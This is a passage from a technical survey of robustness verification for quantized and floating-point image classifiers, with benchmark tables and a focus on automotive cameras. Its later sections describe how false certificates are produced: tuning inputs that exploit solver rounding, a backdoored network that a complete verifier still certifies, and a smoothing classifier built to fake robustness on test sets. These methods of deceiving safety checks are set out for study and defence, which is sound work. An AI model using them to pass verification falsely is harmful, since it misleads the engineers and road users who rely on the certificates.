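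| Bits | Robust in real arithmetic but vulnerable when quantized | Vulnerable in real arithmetic but robust when quantized | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 73.4% | 69.7% | 18 min |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 91.8% | 86.5% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 92.2% | 88.9% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.3% | 91.4% | 5 h 34 min |
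| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 95.5% | 91.4% | 8 h 58 min |
| Original | – | – | 94.7% | 91.4% | – |

Of the 223 images with a real-valued certificate, 7 were vulnerable on the quantized network at 8 bits and 61 at 6 bits. Most of those 61 were probably ordinary errors that an accuracy test would have caught, since clean accuracy and robust accuracy both fell by about 21 percentage points.

Giacobbe and colleagues also trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and computed the largest possible difference between its predictions for two students who differ only in gender. This difference grew from 15 points at 10 bits to 22 points at 6 bits. The mean test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the increase.

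Robust accuracy in the table never falls as the bit width grows, but a single image can lose robustness. The number 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, to 1/4 with two and to 3/8 with three. If a network picks the correct class only when the rounded value exceeds 0.3, it is right with one or three fractional bits and wrong with two. Giacobbe and colleagues built a network with one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs that shows the same effect. For one input and perturbation set, it is robust with one or three fractional bits but vulnerable with two, and for another it is robust only with two. They also found images in the digit classifier that were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10. A certificate for one bit width therefore does not guarantee robustness at another, even a higher one.

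Exact results also show how many vulnerable images an attack misses. An iterative gradient attack designed for quantized networks found every vulnerable image at 10 bits but missed about a tenth of them at 7 bits. Reluplex found adversarial images for the original network, but 20% of them failed to fool the 10-bit version.

The method reached its limit at a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons. At 6 bits, it proved 99% of the tested images robust, with a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes. At 7 bits and above, it timed out on every image.

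### Whether quantization makes verification harder in theory

Verifying a real-valued network with ReLU activations (which replace negative values by zero) is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but every known exact algorithm may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) proves that the corresponding problem for quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe that it also includes harder problems.

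The proof turns statements of the form "for every a there is a b such that ..." into verification problems. One example is the statement that for every bit a there is a bit b different from a. Because a has two possible values, the constructed network uses two-bit words, with one bit for each value. One part of the network always outputs 01, the two values of a. Another part passes on a two-bit input, which gives the b chosen for each value of a. The output condition requires the two words to differ in every position. The input 10 meets this condition, so the statement is true. With k "for every" variables, the words need 2^k bits.

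This construction depends on two assumptions that do not hold for a car. First, the problem description gives the bit width as an ordinary number, so a short description can specify enormous words. Thirty "for every" variables would require words of about a billion bits, but a vehicle's chip uses words of 4, 8 or 32 bits. Second, the output condition applies logical operations to whole words, whereas a robustness claim only compares scores. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that their logic can express more than the usual claims need.

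Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that verification remains NP-complete when the precision is fixed, whether the property is stated in linear constraints or bit-vector logic. They attribute the PSPACE result to bit-vector logic, not to quantization. But their theorem suggests that the unbounded bit width matters too, since bit-vector logic does not raise the complexity once the width is fixed. The PSPACE result is therefore no reason to think that verifying an 8-bit perception network is in a harder complexity class than verifying its real-valued original.

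Quantized networks are difficult to verify in practice because rounding changes the shape of the activation function. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, which suits linear programming, the method many fast verifiers use for real-valued networks. With 8-bit rounding, the ReLU becomes a staircase with up to 256 steps.

### Making the formula smaller

Henzinger and colleagues reduced the solver's work by first computing interval bounds for each neuron, as layer-by-layer verifiers do. In the example neuron, s always lies between 7 and 17, so t lies between 2 and 5. The lower limit of 0 and the upper limit of 12 therefore never take effect, and the verifier can remove both from the formula. The interval also shows that s fits in 6 bits, instead of the 10 that the general rule reserves for the sum of two products of 4-bit numbers. A separate simplification reuses multiplications. If an input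 x feeds two neurons with weights 3 and 6, the formula can compute 3x once and shift it left by one bit to get 6x.

They tested these changes on 391 robustness checks of a 6-bit digit classifier, with perturbations of one to four brightness levels per pixel. The earlier method solved 115 of the checks and the new one 318. The median time for solved checks fell from 2,798 seconds to 5, a factor of about 560. The advertised speed-up of three orders of magnitude comes from a comparison with the earlier method running on an older solver component, which took 8,803 seconds. Success still depended heavily on the size of the perturbation, with the new method solving all 99 checks at one brightness level but only 54 of 97 at four.

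Almost all of the gain came from the intervals and the removal of unnecessary limits. The verifier solved 107 checks without the intervals and 88 without the removal of limits. Leaving out either the shorter variables or the reuse of multiplications reduced the total only to 315 or 316.

### Integer programming

*QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the bit-vector formula with an integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. It treats rounding and clamping together as one staircase function, with a yes-or-no variable for each step.

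QVIP rounds to the nearest integer, so for the example neuron t now stands for the unrounded value 1 + (3x₁ − 2x₂)/4. This value lies between 2.75 and 5.25 over the perturbation set, so the output can only be 3, 4 or 5:

v₃ + v₄ + v₅ = 1

y = 3v₃ + 4v₄ + 5v₅

2.5v₃ + 3.5v₄ + 4.5v₅ ≤ t < 3.5v₃ + 4.5v₄ + 5.5v₅

Exactly one of the three variables is 1. If it is v₄, the output is 4 and t must lie between 3.5 and 4.5. Adding y ≤ 2, the negation of the claim, leaves no solution, so this neuron's output stays above 0.5. The version that drops the remainder violated the same claim.

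Each neuron needs only four constraints, but it also needs one yes-or-no variable for each possible output, so a 6-bit neuron needs 64. Here too, interval analysis removes the variables for outputs the neuron cannot reach. In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, this reduces one neuron's variables from 64 to 9.

Zhang and colleagues repeated Henzinger and colleagues' 391 checks with a two-hour limit on each. QVIP solved all of them, and the SMT verifier solved 315. On those 315, the SMT verifier took about 8,600 seconds in total and QVIP took about 14, each using a single thread.

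Henzinger and colleagues describe the network as having hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, but Zhang and colleagues list the released 6-bit network as having only the layer of 64. The difference matters because, on a network with both layers, the SMT verifier solved 42% of checks for changes of one brightness level, 6% for two, and none for three or four. QVIP, with 28 threads, solved 100%, 96%, 50% and 24% at the same four levels.

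A higher bit width slowed the SMT verifier but often helped QVIP. With changes of up to six brightness levels, QVIP solved 4% of checks on the 6-bit network with two hidden layers. It solved all the checks on the 8-bit version, taking half a second each on average. Zhang and colleagues found that checks take longest near the radius at which images stop being robust. Their 8-bit networks stayed robust at larger radii, which probably explains why the 8-bit checks were easy.

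Zhang and colleagues also computed the largest change per pixel that leaves the prediction constant. It averaged 5 brightness levels on a 4-bit network and 9 on a 6-bit network, and both networks had almost the same clean accuracy, about 97%. The averages cover only the images on which the search finished, which were 59 of 100 for the 4-bit network and 68 of 100 for the 6-bit network. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement with bit width to quantization-aware training and contrast it with the irregular results that Giacobbe and colleagues found after post-training quantization. The two studies differ less than this contrast suggests, because average robustness rose with bit width in both, and the irregular results concern individual images.

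QVIP can also model an attacker who changes a few pixels by any amount, which is closer to a patch attack. Interval analysis helps much less here because the attacker may choose any pixel, so every input interval has to cover the full brightness range. The published experiments test only small changes to all pixels.

### Binarized networks

A binarized network uses a single bit for each weight and activation, usually representing −1 or +1. The product of two values is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so a neuron only has to count agreements and compare the count with a threshold. Verifiers can encode this as a Boolean formula and give it to a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy it. Zhang and colleagues describe QVIP as a generalisation of an early encoding of this kind.

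Other methods for binarized networks estimate how many inputs violate a claim instead of looking for one. Some use approximate counting, and others use binary decision diagrams, which represent a Boolean function as a graph. Zhang and colleagues think decision diagrams are hard to extend to networks with several bits, because there are too many possible states. Henzinger and colleagues say binarized networks are also uncommon in practice, and their lower accuracy is one likely reason.

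### The distance to a production detector

The table compares the exact verifiers for networks quantized to several bits. All the networks classify MNIST digits, and the perturbation is the largest change allowed to each pixel, measured in brightness levels.

| Verifier | Hidden layers | Bits | Perturbation | Checks solved | Time per solved check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues (SMT) | 64 and 32 | 8 | 1 or 2 | Most of 300 | 3 h 41 min (median) |
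| Henzinger and colleagues (SMT) | 64, or 64 and 32 | 6 | 1 to 4 | 318 of 391 | 5 s (median) |
| QVIP | 64 | 6 | 1 to 4 | 391 of 391 | 2.6 s (mean) |
| QVIP | 64 and 32 | 6 | 4 | 12 of 49 | 16 min (mean) |
| QVIP | 64 and 32 | 8 | 10 | 48 of 48 | 3 s (mean) |

The larger of these networks has about 52,650 parameters. ResNet-50, the image classifier on which the *SysNoise* experiments built a detector, has about 25 million, nearly 500 times as many. A colour image of 1,280 by 960 pixels contains 3.7 million input values, compared with 784 for a digit. Henzinger and colleagues write that a deep image classifier may need more than a billion operations for one image, whereas the digit classifier needs roughly 100,000. Adding a layer of 32 neurons made most of the SMT verifier's checks time out, so faster computers alone are unlikely to make it practical for networks as large as ResNet-50. Lechner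 and colleagues therefore train networks whose robustness can be proved with interval bounds, which take little computation.

Verifying a detector also requires a different claim. The claim that a pedestrian's score stays above the detection threshold is a linear constraint, and QVIP can handle any claim made up of such constraints. Removing duplicate boxes is harder to encode because it usually compares ratios of areas, which are not linear in the box coordinates. No exact verifier for a quantized detector appears to have been published. Mixed precision, where layers have different bit widths, is less of an obstacle in principle because QVIP's definitions allow it, although Zhang and colleagues tested only networks with the same bit width in every layer.

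More recent work mostly extends verification in other directions. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) concerns an attacker who flips bits inside the network instead of changing the image. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) replaces the usual solvers with Ising solvers, which search for the lowest-energy state of a system of two-valued variables.

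Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, still describe exact methods as computationally demanding and hard to scale. They enclose the staircase-shaped function produced by rounding and clamping in a band between two parallel lines. The band takes much less computation to pass through the network, but it includes outputs that cannot occur. Their method bounds the difference between the original and quantized networks' outputs, not robustness itself, and they tested it on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

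### The rounding rule in the proof

Changing the rounding rule alone reversed the result for the example neuron. An exact certificate therefore applies to the deployed network only if the formula uses the same rounding rule as the vehicle's chip.

The verifiers described here do not all round the same way. Giacobbe and colleagues drop the fraction, so 2.75 becomes 2, while QVIP rounds it to 3. QVIP also rounds 2.5 up to 3, while Debbas and colleagues round it to the nearest even number, 2.

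Mistakes can also arise inside a single verifier. Giacobbe and colleagues describe their operation as rounding towards zero but encode it as an arithmetic right shift, which rounds down. The two agree for positive sums, but −5 divided by 4 gives −1 when rounded towards zero and −2 when shifted. If the neuron then adds a bias of 3, it outputs 2 or 1 respectively.

The verified model and the deployed network may also scale values differently. These verifiers divide by powers of two, which takes only a shift, whereas the scheme of Jacob and colleagues also needs an integer multiplication. A bit-vector formula can include that multiplication, but the published running times are for formulas without it. The formulas also assume that sums never overflow, so the chip's accumulator has to be wide enough to hold the sums for every input in the perturbation set.

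Before relying on a certificate, an engineer can run the same inputs through the encoded arithmetic and the vehicle's chip and compare every layer's output bit by bit. A single difference shows that the certificate describes a different network from the one on the chip. Agreement on a sample is weaker evidence, because the two may differ only on rare values, such as exact ties. The inputs should therefore include values that fall on rounding boundaries and at the clamping limits.

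## Training networks whose quantized form can be certified

Exact verifiers try to prove that a finished network is robust. Engineers who control the training can choose weights that make this proof easy. Most methods for doing so are based on interval bound propagation (IBP). *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) turned IBP into a practical training method for full-precision models.

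### Interval bound propagation

Every input value starts with a lower bound of x − ε and an upper bound of x + ε. The method then computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron, layer by layer. An affine layer, such as a convolution, multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. For this step the method converts the bounds into a centre μ and a radius r:

μ = (l + u)/2,  r = (u − l)/2

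μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W| r

l′ = μ′ − r′,  u′ = μ′ + r′

Here |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so it turns the bounds into max(0, l′) and max(0, u′). After the last layer, subtracting the highest upper bound on any other class's score from the lower bound on the correct class's score gives a lower bound on the margin. If this bound is positive, the input is certified. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

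For a network trained in the ordinary way, IBP bounds are usually too wide to prove anything. Suppose an input lies between 0.9 and 1.1, two neurons h₁ and h₂ both copy it, and the margin is h₁ − h₂ + 0.1. The true margin is always 0.1. IBP bounds each neuron separately, so it combines h₁ = 0.9 with h₂ = 1.1 and gets a lower bound of −0.1. These errors compound with depth. If each neuron has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, a layer multiplies the radius by 10, and five such layers multiply it by up to 100,000. A real perturbation typically grows far less, because positive and negative contributions partly cancel.

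Training can remove most of this slack. Gowal and colleagues construct a set of worst-case scores, with the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class, and minimise

κ · (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores).

The second term rewards weights that keep the intervals narrow. Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then gradually lowers κ to 1/2 and raises ε to its target. The results were worse without the gradual rise in ε. A refinement subtracts the last-layer weights of the two classes before computing the bound, so a neuron with equal weight in both scores cancels out of the margin.

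After this training, IBP's simple bounds came close to the exact answer. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, IBP failed to certify a correct prediction for 68.4% of test images, and an exact solver failed for 68.0%. The gap was wider at ε = 2/255, where IBP failed for 55.9% and the exact solver for 50.0%.

### Bounds that include the rounding

Lechner and colleagues extended the method to integer networks as quantization-aware interval bound propagation (QA-IBP). The affine step is the same, except that the weights and biases are integers. The method then multiplies both bounds by the layer's scale, rounds them down, and clamps them to the range of the integer format. Rounding and clamping preserve order, as a ReLU does, so the results are still valid bounds despite the staircase shape that makes rounding difficult for linear programming.

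The two-input neuron from the previous section illustrates the steps. Its first stored input lies between 5 and 7, its second lies between 2 and 4, and their weights are 3 and −2. The weighted sum has centre 3·6 − 2·3 = 12 and radius 3 + 2 = 5, so it lies between 7 and 17. Dividing these bounds by 4 and rounding down gives 1 and 4, and adding the bias of 1 gives 2 and 5. The lower bound of 2 is exact, so the output is not always at least 3.

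The method uses straight-through gradients to handle rounding during training. For each wrong class whose upper bound reaches the correct class's lower bound, the loss adds the size of the overlap. It is zero once the bounds separate. Gowal and colleagues found that cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, gave better certified accuracy than a hinge loss of this type, so the method may have room for improvement.

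The bounds can still fail to settle an image after training, so Lechner and colleagues added a complete verification procedure:

1. Put the whole perturbation set, a box of integer images, on a list.
2. Take a box from the list and compute its output bounds. If they prove the class constant, discard the box.
3. Otherwise, run a gradient attack inside the box. If it finds an adversarial image, report the network as vulnerable.
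4. If the attack fails, cut the box in two along its widest input dimension and put both halves on the list.
5. When the list is empty, report the network as robust.

The procedure always terminates because the inputs are integers. In the worst case, it splits the boxes until each contains a single image, for which the upper and lower bounds are equal. Unlike the solvers behind the earlier verifiers, it runs on a GPU, because the bounds and the attack consist of ordinary network operations.

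In practice, splitting contributed little, and almost all of the certificates came from bounds that training had already made narrow. Cutting each of a digit's 784 pixels once would produce 2^784 boxes, and the experiments stopped after 20 seconds per image. On MNIST at ε = 4, splitting reduced the share of undecided images from 3.51% to 3.47%. On Fashion-MNIST, the share fell from 19.23% to 18.51%.

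### Results on small images

Lechner and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 8-bit weights and activations. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly (clean) and the percentage also proved robust, with ε in brightness levels. Henzinger and colleagues reported the figures for both solver-based methods.

| Method | MNIST clean | MNIST ε = 1 | MNIST ε = 4 | Fashion-MNIST clean | Fashion-MNIST ε = 1 | Fashion-MNIST ε = 4 |
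|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues | 97.1 | 92 | 0 | 85.6 | 44 | 0 |
| Henzinger and colleagues | 97.1 | 99 | 53 | 85.6 | 76 | 36 |
| QA-IBP | 99.2 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 86.3 | 80.0 | 59.8 |

The 99% for Henzinger and colleagues exceeds their clean accuracy because they checked only a subset of the images. The rows also describe different networks. The solvers checked smaller ones that were not trained for robustness, so the table reflects both training and verification and cannot be used to rank the verifiers alone.

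The gain required long training. Lechner and colleagues report 5 million training steps of 512 images each, or about 43,000 passes through the MNIST training set.

The method failed on CIFAR-10. With weak weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the network reached 83.1% clean accuracy but no certified accuracy. With stronger weight decay, it certified 34.1% of images at ε = 1, but clean accuracy fell to 39.6%. Larger networks were accurate but not certifiable. Lechner and colleagues traced the failure to clamping. For example, ordinary images might keep an 8-bit activation well inside its range of 0 to 255 while its computed upper bound reaches 400. Clamping cuts the bound to 255. Small changes in the weights then don't move the bound, so the gradient is zero and training cannot narrow the interval. They suggest setting the number ranges from the computed bounds instead of from ordinary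 activations.

### Training against rounded weights

*Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) introduces CACTUS, which trains a network to withstand the worst combination of weight changes, each up to η, without rounding during training. Rounding with step q moves a weight by at most q/2, so these changes include quantization whenever q ≤ 2η. The true worst-case loss is then an upper limit on the quantized network's loss, but training only approximates it with a gradient search.

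They compared CACTUS with their own re-run of QA-IBP and with SABR, a certified training method that ignores quantization and computes intervals for small boxes around attacked images. These are their CIFAR-10 results in per cent:

| ε | Training | Clean, full precision | Certified, full precision | Clean, 8 bits | Certified, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.2 | 62.8 | 68.3 | 17.9 |
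| 2/255 | QA-IBP | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.5 | 56.9 |
| 2/255 | CACTUS | 75.8 | 60.7 | 71.2 | 58.3 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.4 | 35.1 | 42.2 | 1.1 |
| 8/255 | QA-IBP | 36.8 | 22.5 | 32.6 | 20.8 |
| 8/255 | CACTUS | 51.3 | 32.7 | 49.4 | 28.8 |

Something other than rounding may have damaged the CIFAR-10 networks in the SABR rows. Those rows are therefore doubtful evidence that certified training is nearly worthless after 8-bit conversion unless it anticipates the conversion. Converting the SABR network to 16-bit floating point, which is normally almost harmless, halved its certified accuracy at ε = 2/255, from 62.8% to 31.3%. On TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, 8-bit conversion lowered SABR's certified accuracy only from 18.7% to 16.5%.

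The theory does not explain the best value of η either. If a layer's largest weight is 1, the 8-bit step is about 0.008 and an η of 0.004 is enough. Yet certified accuracy at 8 bits and ε = 8/255 rose from 16.7% with η = 0.1 to 28.8% with η = 0.25.

The certificates are also weaker than those of QA-IBP. The theorem covers only the rounding of weights, and Xu and Singh certify with αβ-CROWN, a verifier usually applied to networks over the real numbers. Integer chips also round activations. Unless the verifier models that rounding too, the 8-bit figures apply only to a network with rounded weights and exact activations.

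### Smoothing with integer noise

Randomized smoothing needs no bounds on the network's inner layers, so it can handle larger models. But the usual version adds real-valued Gaussian noise, which an integer-only chip cannot do. Rounding the noise first would change its distribution and undermine the proof. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses noise from a discrete Gaussian, which takes only values on a grid and gives each value n a probability proportional to exp(−n²/2σ²).

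The certified radius has the same form as before, with the discrete distribution function in place of Φ. The chip can look up that function's inverse in a stored table and avoid square roots by comparing squared lengths. The proof seems to need more care where it uses the one-dimensional distribution for every direction of attack, because noise on a grid, unlike continuous Gaussian noise, is not the same in every direction. With σ = 0.25, or about 64 brightness levels, the grid is so fine by comparison that the error should be tiny.

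To certify an image, the method first runs the network on 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely class, then on 100,000 more to find a lower limit on that class's probability with 99.9% confidence. On CIFAR-10, an 8-bit ResNet-20 reached certified accuracy similar to that of the full-precision model. Certifying each image on a desktop processor took 55.8 seconds with the 8-bit model and 194.4 seconds with the full-precision one. On larger photographs, with a ResNet-50 and 10,000 copies, the time fell from 159.9 seconds to 29.5.

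A car would need more than one copy of each image to make a prediction, but not 100,000. At the measured speed, processing 100 copies of a 32-by-32 image takes about 56 milliseconds, while a camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds. An automotive accelerator is much faster than a desktop processor, but the images it has to process are also much larger.

### Choosing the bit width of each layer

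Some layers tolerate low precision better than others, so mixed precision gives each layer its own bit widths. A 50-layer network with four options per layer for the weights and four for the activations has about 10^60 combinations. *ARQ* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) searches them by reinforcement learning. An agent proposes bit widths within a fixed computing budget, briefly retrains the network on noisy images, and receives a reward equal to the change in average certified radius under smoothing.

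Rewarding accuracy on noisy images would take less compute but would be misleading, because the certified radius does not grow in proportion to accuracy. With σ = 0.5, raising the probability of the correct class from 0.98 to 0.99 lengthens the radius by 0.14, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthens it by 0.13. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 adds nothing, because smoothing certifies only classes with a probability above one half.

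The search saves time by reusing the original model's certification, which lets it test each candidate with only 500 noisy copies per image. It still took 72 hours for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. These are the average certified radii for networks that use about 1.5% of the original's bit operations, a measure of computation that counts bit widths:

| Network and noise level | Full precision | Uniform 4 bits | ARQ |
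|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, σ = 0.25 | 0.488 | 0.460 | 0.472 |
| ResNet-50, σ = 1.00 | 0.914 | 0.884 | 0.916 |
| MobileNetV2, σ = 0.25 | 0.457 | 0.376 | 0.385 |
| MobileNetV2, σ = 1.00 | 0.846 | 0.757 | 0.774 |

The search's advantage over using four bits in every layer is consistent but small. For MobileNetV2 at σ = 1, using five bits in every layer gave 0.776, as good as the search, but took an estimated 21.6 milliseconds per batch compared with the search's 17.1. The evaluation used 500 images, so ResNet-50's small gain over full precision at σ = 1 could easily be chance.

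An 8-bit network trained to resist attacks had an average certified radius of 0.03 at σ = 0.25, compared with 0.43 for ARQ on the same architecture. Training against attacks had not made the network tolerant of Gaussian noise, so randomized smoothing could certify almost nothing.

### The distance to a camera in a car

The main drawback of interval training is lower clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues trained full-precision networks on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with ε = 1/255. Ordinary training gave 51% clean accuracy, while IBP gave 16% clean accuracy and 6% certified accuracy. Adversarial training gave 48% clean accuracy and 30% accuracy under PGD, but no certificates. For an engineer whose system has to detect pedestrians every day and adversarial images rarely if ever, the adversarially trained network is the better choice. Later methods narrow the gap in clean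 accuracy but don't close it. On TinyImageNet at ε = 4/255, the 8-bit CACTUS network classified 30.8% of images correctly and had certificates for 17.3%.

All the networks in these experiments assign one label to an image. Interval bounds could cover a detector's score threshold, but the removal of duplicate boxes is as awkward for them as it is for exact verifiers.

Printed patches fall outside the perturbation sets. At ε = 8/255 no pixel may change by more than 8 brightness levels, but a sticker can turn white pixels black. The smoothing radii are also too short, since a 6-by-6 patch can change a colour image by a Euclidean distance of up to √108, about 10.4, and the average radii in the ARQ table are all below 1. Intervals can describe a patch at a known position by giving its pixels the full brightness range and fixing the rest. But a 6-by-6 patch has 729 possible positions in a 32-by-32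 image, and each needs its own bounds. The intervals inside the patch also start out 16 times as wide as at ε = 8/255.

Certified training scales far better than verifying an arbitrary network. The ImageNet network had 1.8 million hidden neurons, while the exact verifiers for quantized networks could handle only about a hundred or, in easy cases, a couple of thousand. QA-IBP decided most images within 20 seconds on networks larger than those that took the first solver hours. However, the accuracy figures suggest that the certified network may be too inaccurate to use. Certification can also require a lot of computation after training. In the main experiment of *Training Under Challenge* (2026), an exhaustive study, it took about as much computation as training.

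The reply also holds only if the manufacturer controls the training. A network bought from a supplier who did not train on the bounds will usually have intervals too wide for certification. Even if a network was trained on the bounds, fine-tuning it on ordinary images can widen its intervals, so each retraining has to include the worst-case loss, and the engineers have to recompute the certificates for the new weights.

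## Floating-point rounding and false certificates

A certificate can be false even when its mathematics is correct and nobody has quantized the network, because computers run both the verifier and the full-precision model in floating point, which rounds the result of almost every operation. Errors can enter in three places:

- Rounding inside the verifier can make a computed bound or certified radius slightly too generous.
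- Rounding inside the running network can push a small positive margin below zero.
- The running network may add its numbers in an order that the verifier did not assume, which changes the rounding errors.

### Addition in a different order

A 32-bit floating-point number (float32) keeps 24 significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Just above 1 the gap is about 0.0000001, but from 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, upwards it is 2. The number 16,777,217 therefore has no float32 representation, and 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Szász and colleagues use sums of three terms to show the consequence. In float32,

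(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

With 64-bit numbers (float64), which keep 53 binary digits, both sums are 1.

A neuron adds hundreds or thousands of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of images the network processes at once. Trained networks rarely add numbers as unequal as 2²⁴ and 1, so the resulting differences in the rounded sums are usually tiny, but they are irregular. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed one pixel of an image by up to 10⁻⁶ and found that the network's scores varied irregularly. No ReLU switched on or off, so in exact arithmetic the scores would have changed linearly.

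### False certificates from complete verifiers

A complete verifier certifies every robust input, even one with almost no margin. Jia and Rinard exploited this in MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns a ReLU network into a mixed-integer linear program and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial solver that works in float64. They dimmed a certified test image until dimming it by about another ten-millionth would have made certification fail. They then used MIPVerify to find the image with the smallest margin in the perturbation set. A random search changed that image's pixels by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ at a time until the network, when run, assigned the image to another class.

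They tried this on 32 MNIST digits and 32 CIFAR-10 photographs, with five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a widely used software library. The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the successes, and the other four methods for 8 to 18 each. Some of the failures were caused by solver timeouts, so more cases may be vulnerable.

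These images were dimmed to lie at the edge of robustness, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) left its test images unaltered and chose the radius instead. Jin and colleagues moved each MNIST image towards the decision boundary in small steps until its class changed, then used a verifier to check whether the network was robust at exactly that distance. Any certificate at that radius should be false, because the misclassified image lies within it. A verifier based on Gurobi issued certificates for 1,531 of 9,671 images on an ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons. β-CROWN, which propagates bounds through the layers, did so for 53 of 2,078 images on a network with a single hidden neuron. Jin and colleagues measured these distances in ordinary floating point, so some of the adversarial images may lie just outside the radius.

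Looser verifiers have some protection because their bounds leave a margin. CROWN, an earlier relative of β-CROWN, certified 29 of the 32 original digits that Jia and Rinard used but none of the dimmed ones. This protection disappeared when Jia and Rinard chose the weights themselves. CROWN merges consecutive layers whose ReLUs are always active into a single layer, which rounds differently from the running network's layer-by-layer calculation. They built a small network in which this difference determined the predicted class, and a final multiplication by 10⁷ made its scores look normal.

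An attacker who supplies the network can also target the solver. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) built a network with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. A complete verifier still certified the network as robust. Szász and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, attribute the failure to numerical errors in the solver. They report that the network fools only verifiers that use some form of optimisation, and that verifiers based purely on propagating bounds detect the backdoor.

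### Certified radii that are too long

Even a linear classifier can have a false certificate. Its distance from the decision boundary is

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

and in real arithmetic no adversarial example lies closer than R. A computer rounds the sum, the norm and the quotient, so the R it reports may be too large. Jin and colleagues took the nearest point on the boundary and searched the floating-point numbers around it for an input that changed class within the reported R. On random classifiers with up to 100 inputs, the success rate levelled off at about 50%. It was about 5% when they counted only perturbations that were provably no longer than R. For classifiers trained to separate pairs of MNIST digits, the highest success rates were 23.24% and 0.16% under the same two rules.

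For one of these digits, the error in R was in the 13th decimal place. No fixed allowance subtracted from R would cover every possible error. With extreme inputs and weights, Jin and colleagues produced errors of about 1,000. For the same reason, Jia and Rinard object to verifying a network at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999.

Interval arithmetic with directed rounding does give a guarantee, because it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and the certifier reports the lower end of the final interval as R. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero. Jin and colleagues prove that the method works for any certificate built from operations with sound interval versions, but they tested it only on linear classifiers.

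### Randomized smoothing

The proof behind randomized smoothing relies on two close images sharing most of their possible noisy copies, so that the classifier cannot treat them very differently. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that rounding can destroy this overlap. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value a, it rounds the sum, and the remaining digits contain information about a. A classifier can detect this by taking the noisy value x, computing (x − a) + a in floating point, and returning class 1 only if the result equals x exactly.

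With a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, nearly all of 100,000 noisy copies of a passed this test, and smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around a. The value 0 is within that radius, at a distance of 0.82, but only 46% of its noisy copies passed, so the smoothed classifier puts it in class 0. The certificate is false by a wide margin, unlike the linear ones.

The traces give stronger evidence of the original image when combined across thousands of pixel values. With σ = 1, most brightness values have a neighbour, at most 2 levels away, that could have produced fewer than 99% of their noisy copies. If this holds for half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that an image with those values replaced by their neighbours could have produced the same noisy copy is below 0.99^1536, or about 2 in 10 million. Voráček and Hein used this to construct a classifier that sorts CIFAR-10 images into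 two groups. Smoothing certified all 1,000 test images at radius 3, although every one had an adversarial example within distance 1.

They warn that a company could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network so that the fake robustness appears only near the images of a known or leaked test set. They compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected the laboratory emissions test.

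Voráček and Hein's repair needs only a source of fair coin tosses. For images, whose pixels already take a limited set of values, it is about as fast as ordinary smoothing. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, the sound certificates were very similar to the unsound ones. Jin and colleagues, however, report attack success rates of up to 21% against smoothing certificates on MNIST, where the stated probability of error was 0.1%. The two findings are compatible if most of the false radii were only slightly too long. The integer-noise smoothing of Lin, Lou and colleagues avoids floating-point rounding, but Voráček and Hein consider its certificates approximate because the radius is derived from the continuous normal distribution.

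### Theoretical and practical soundness

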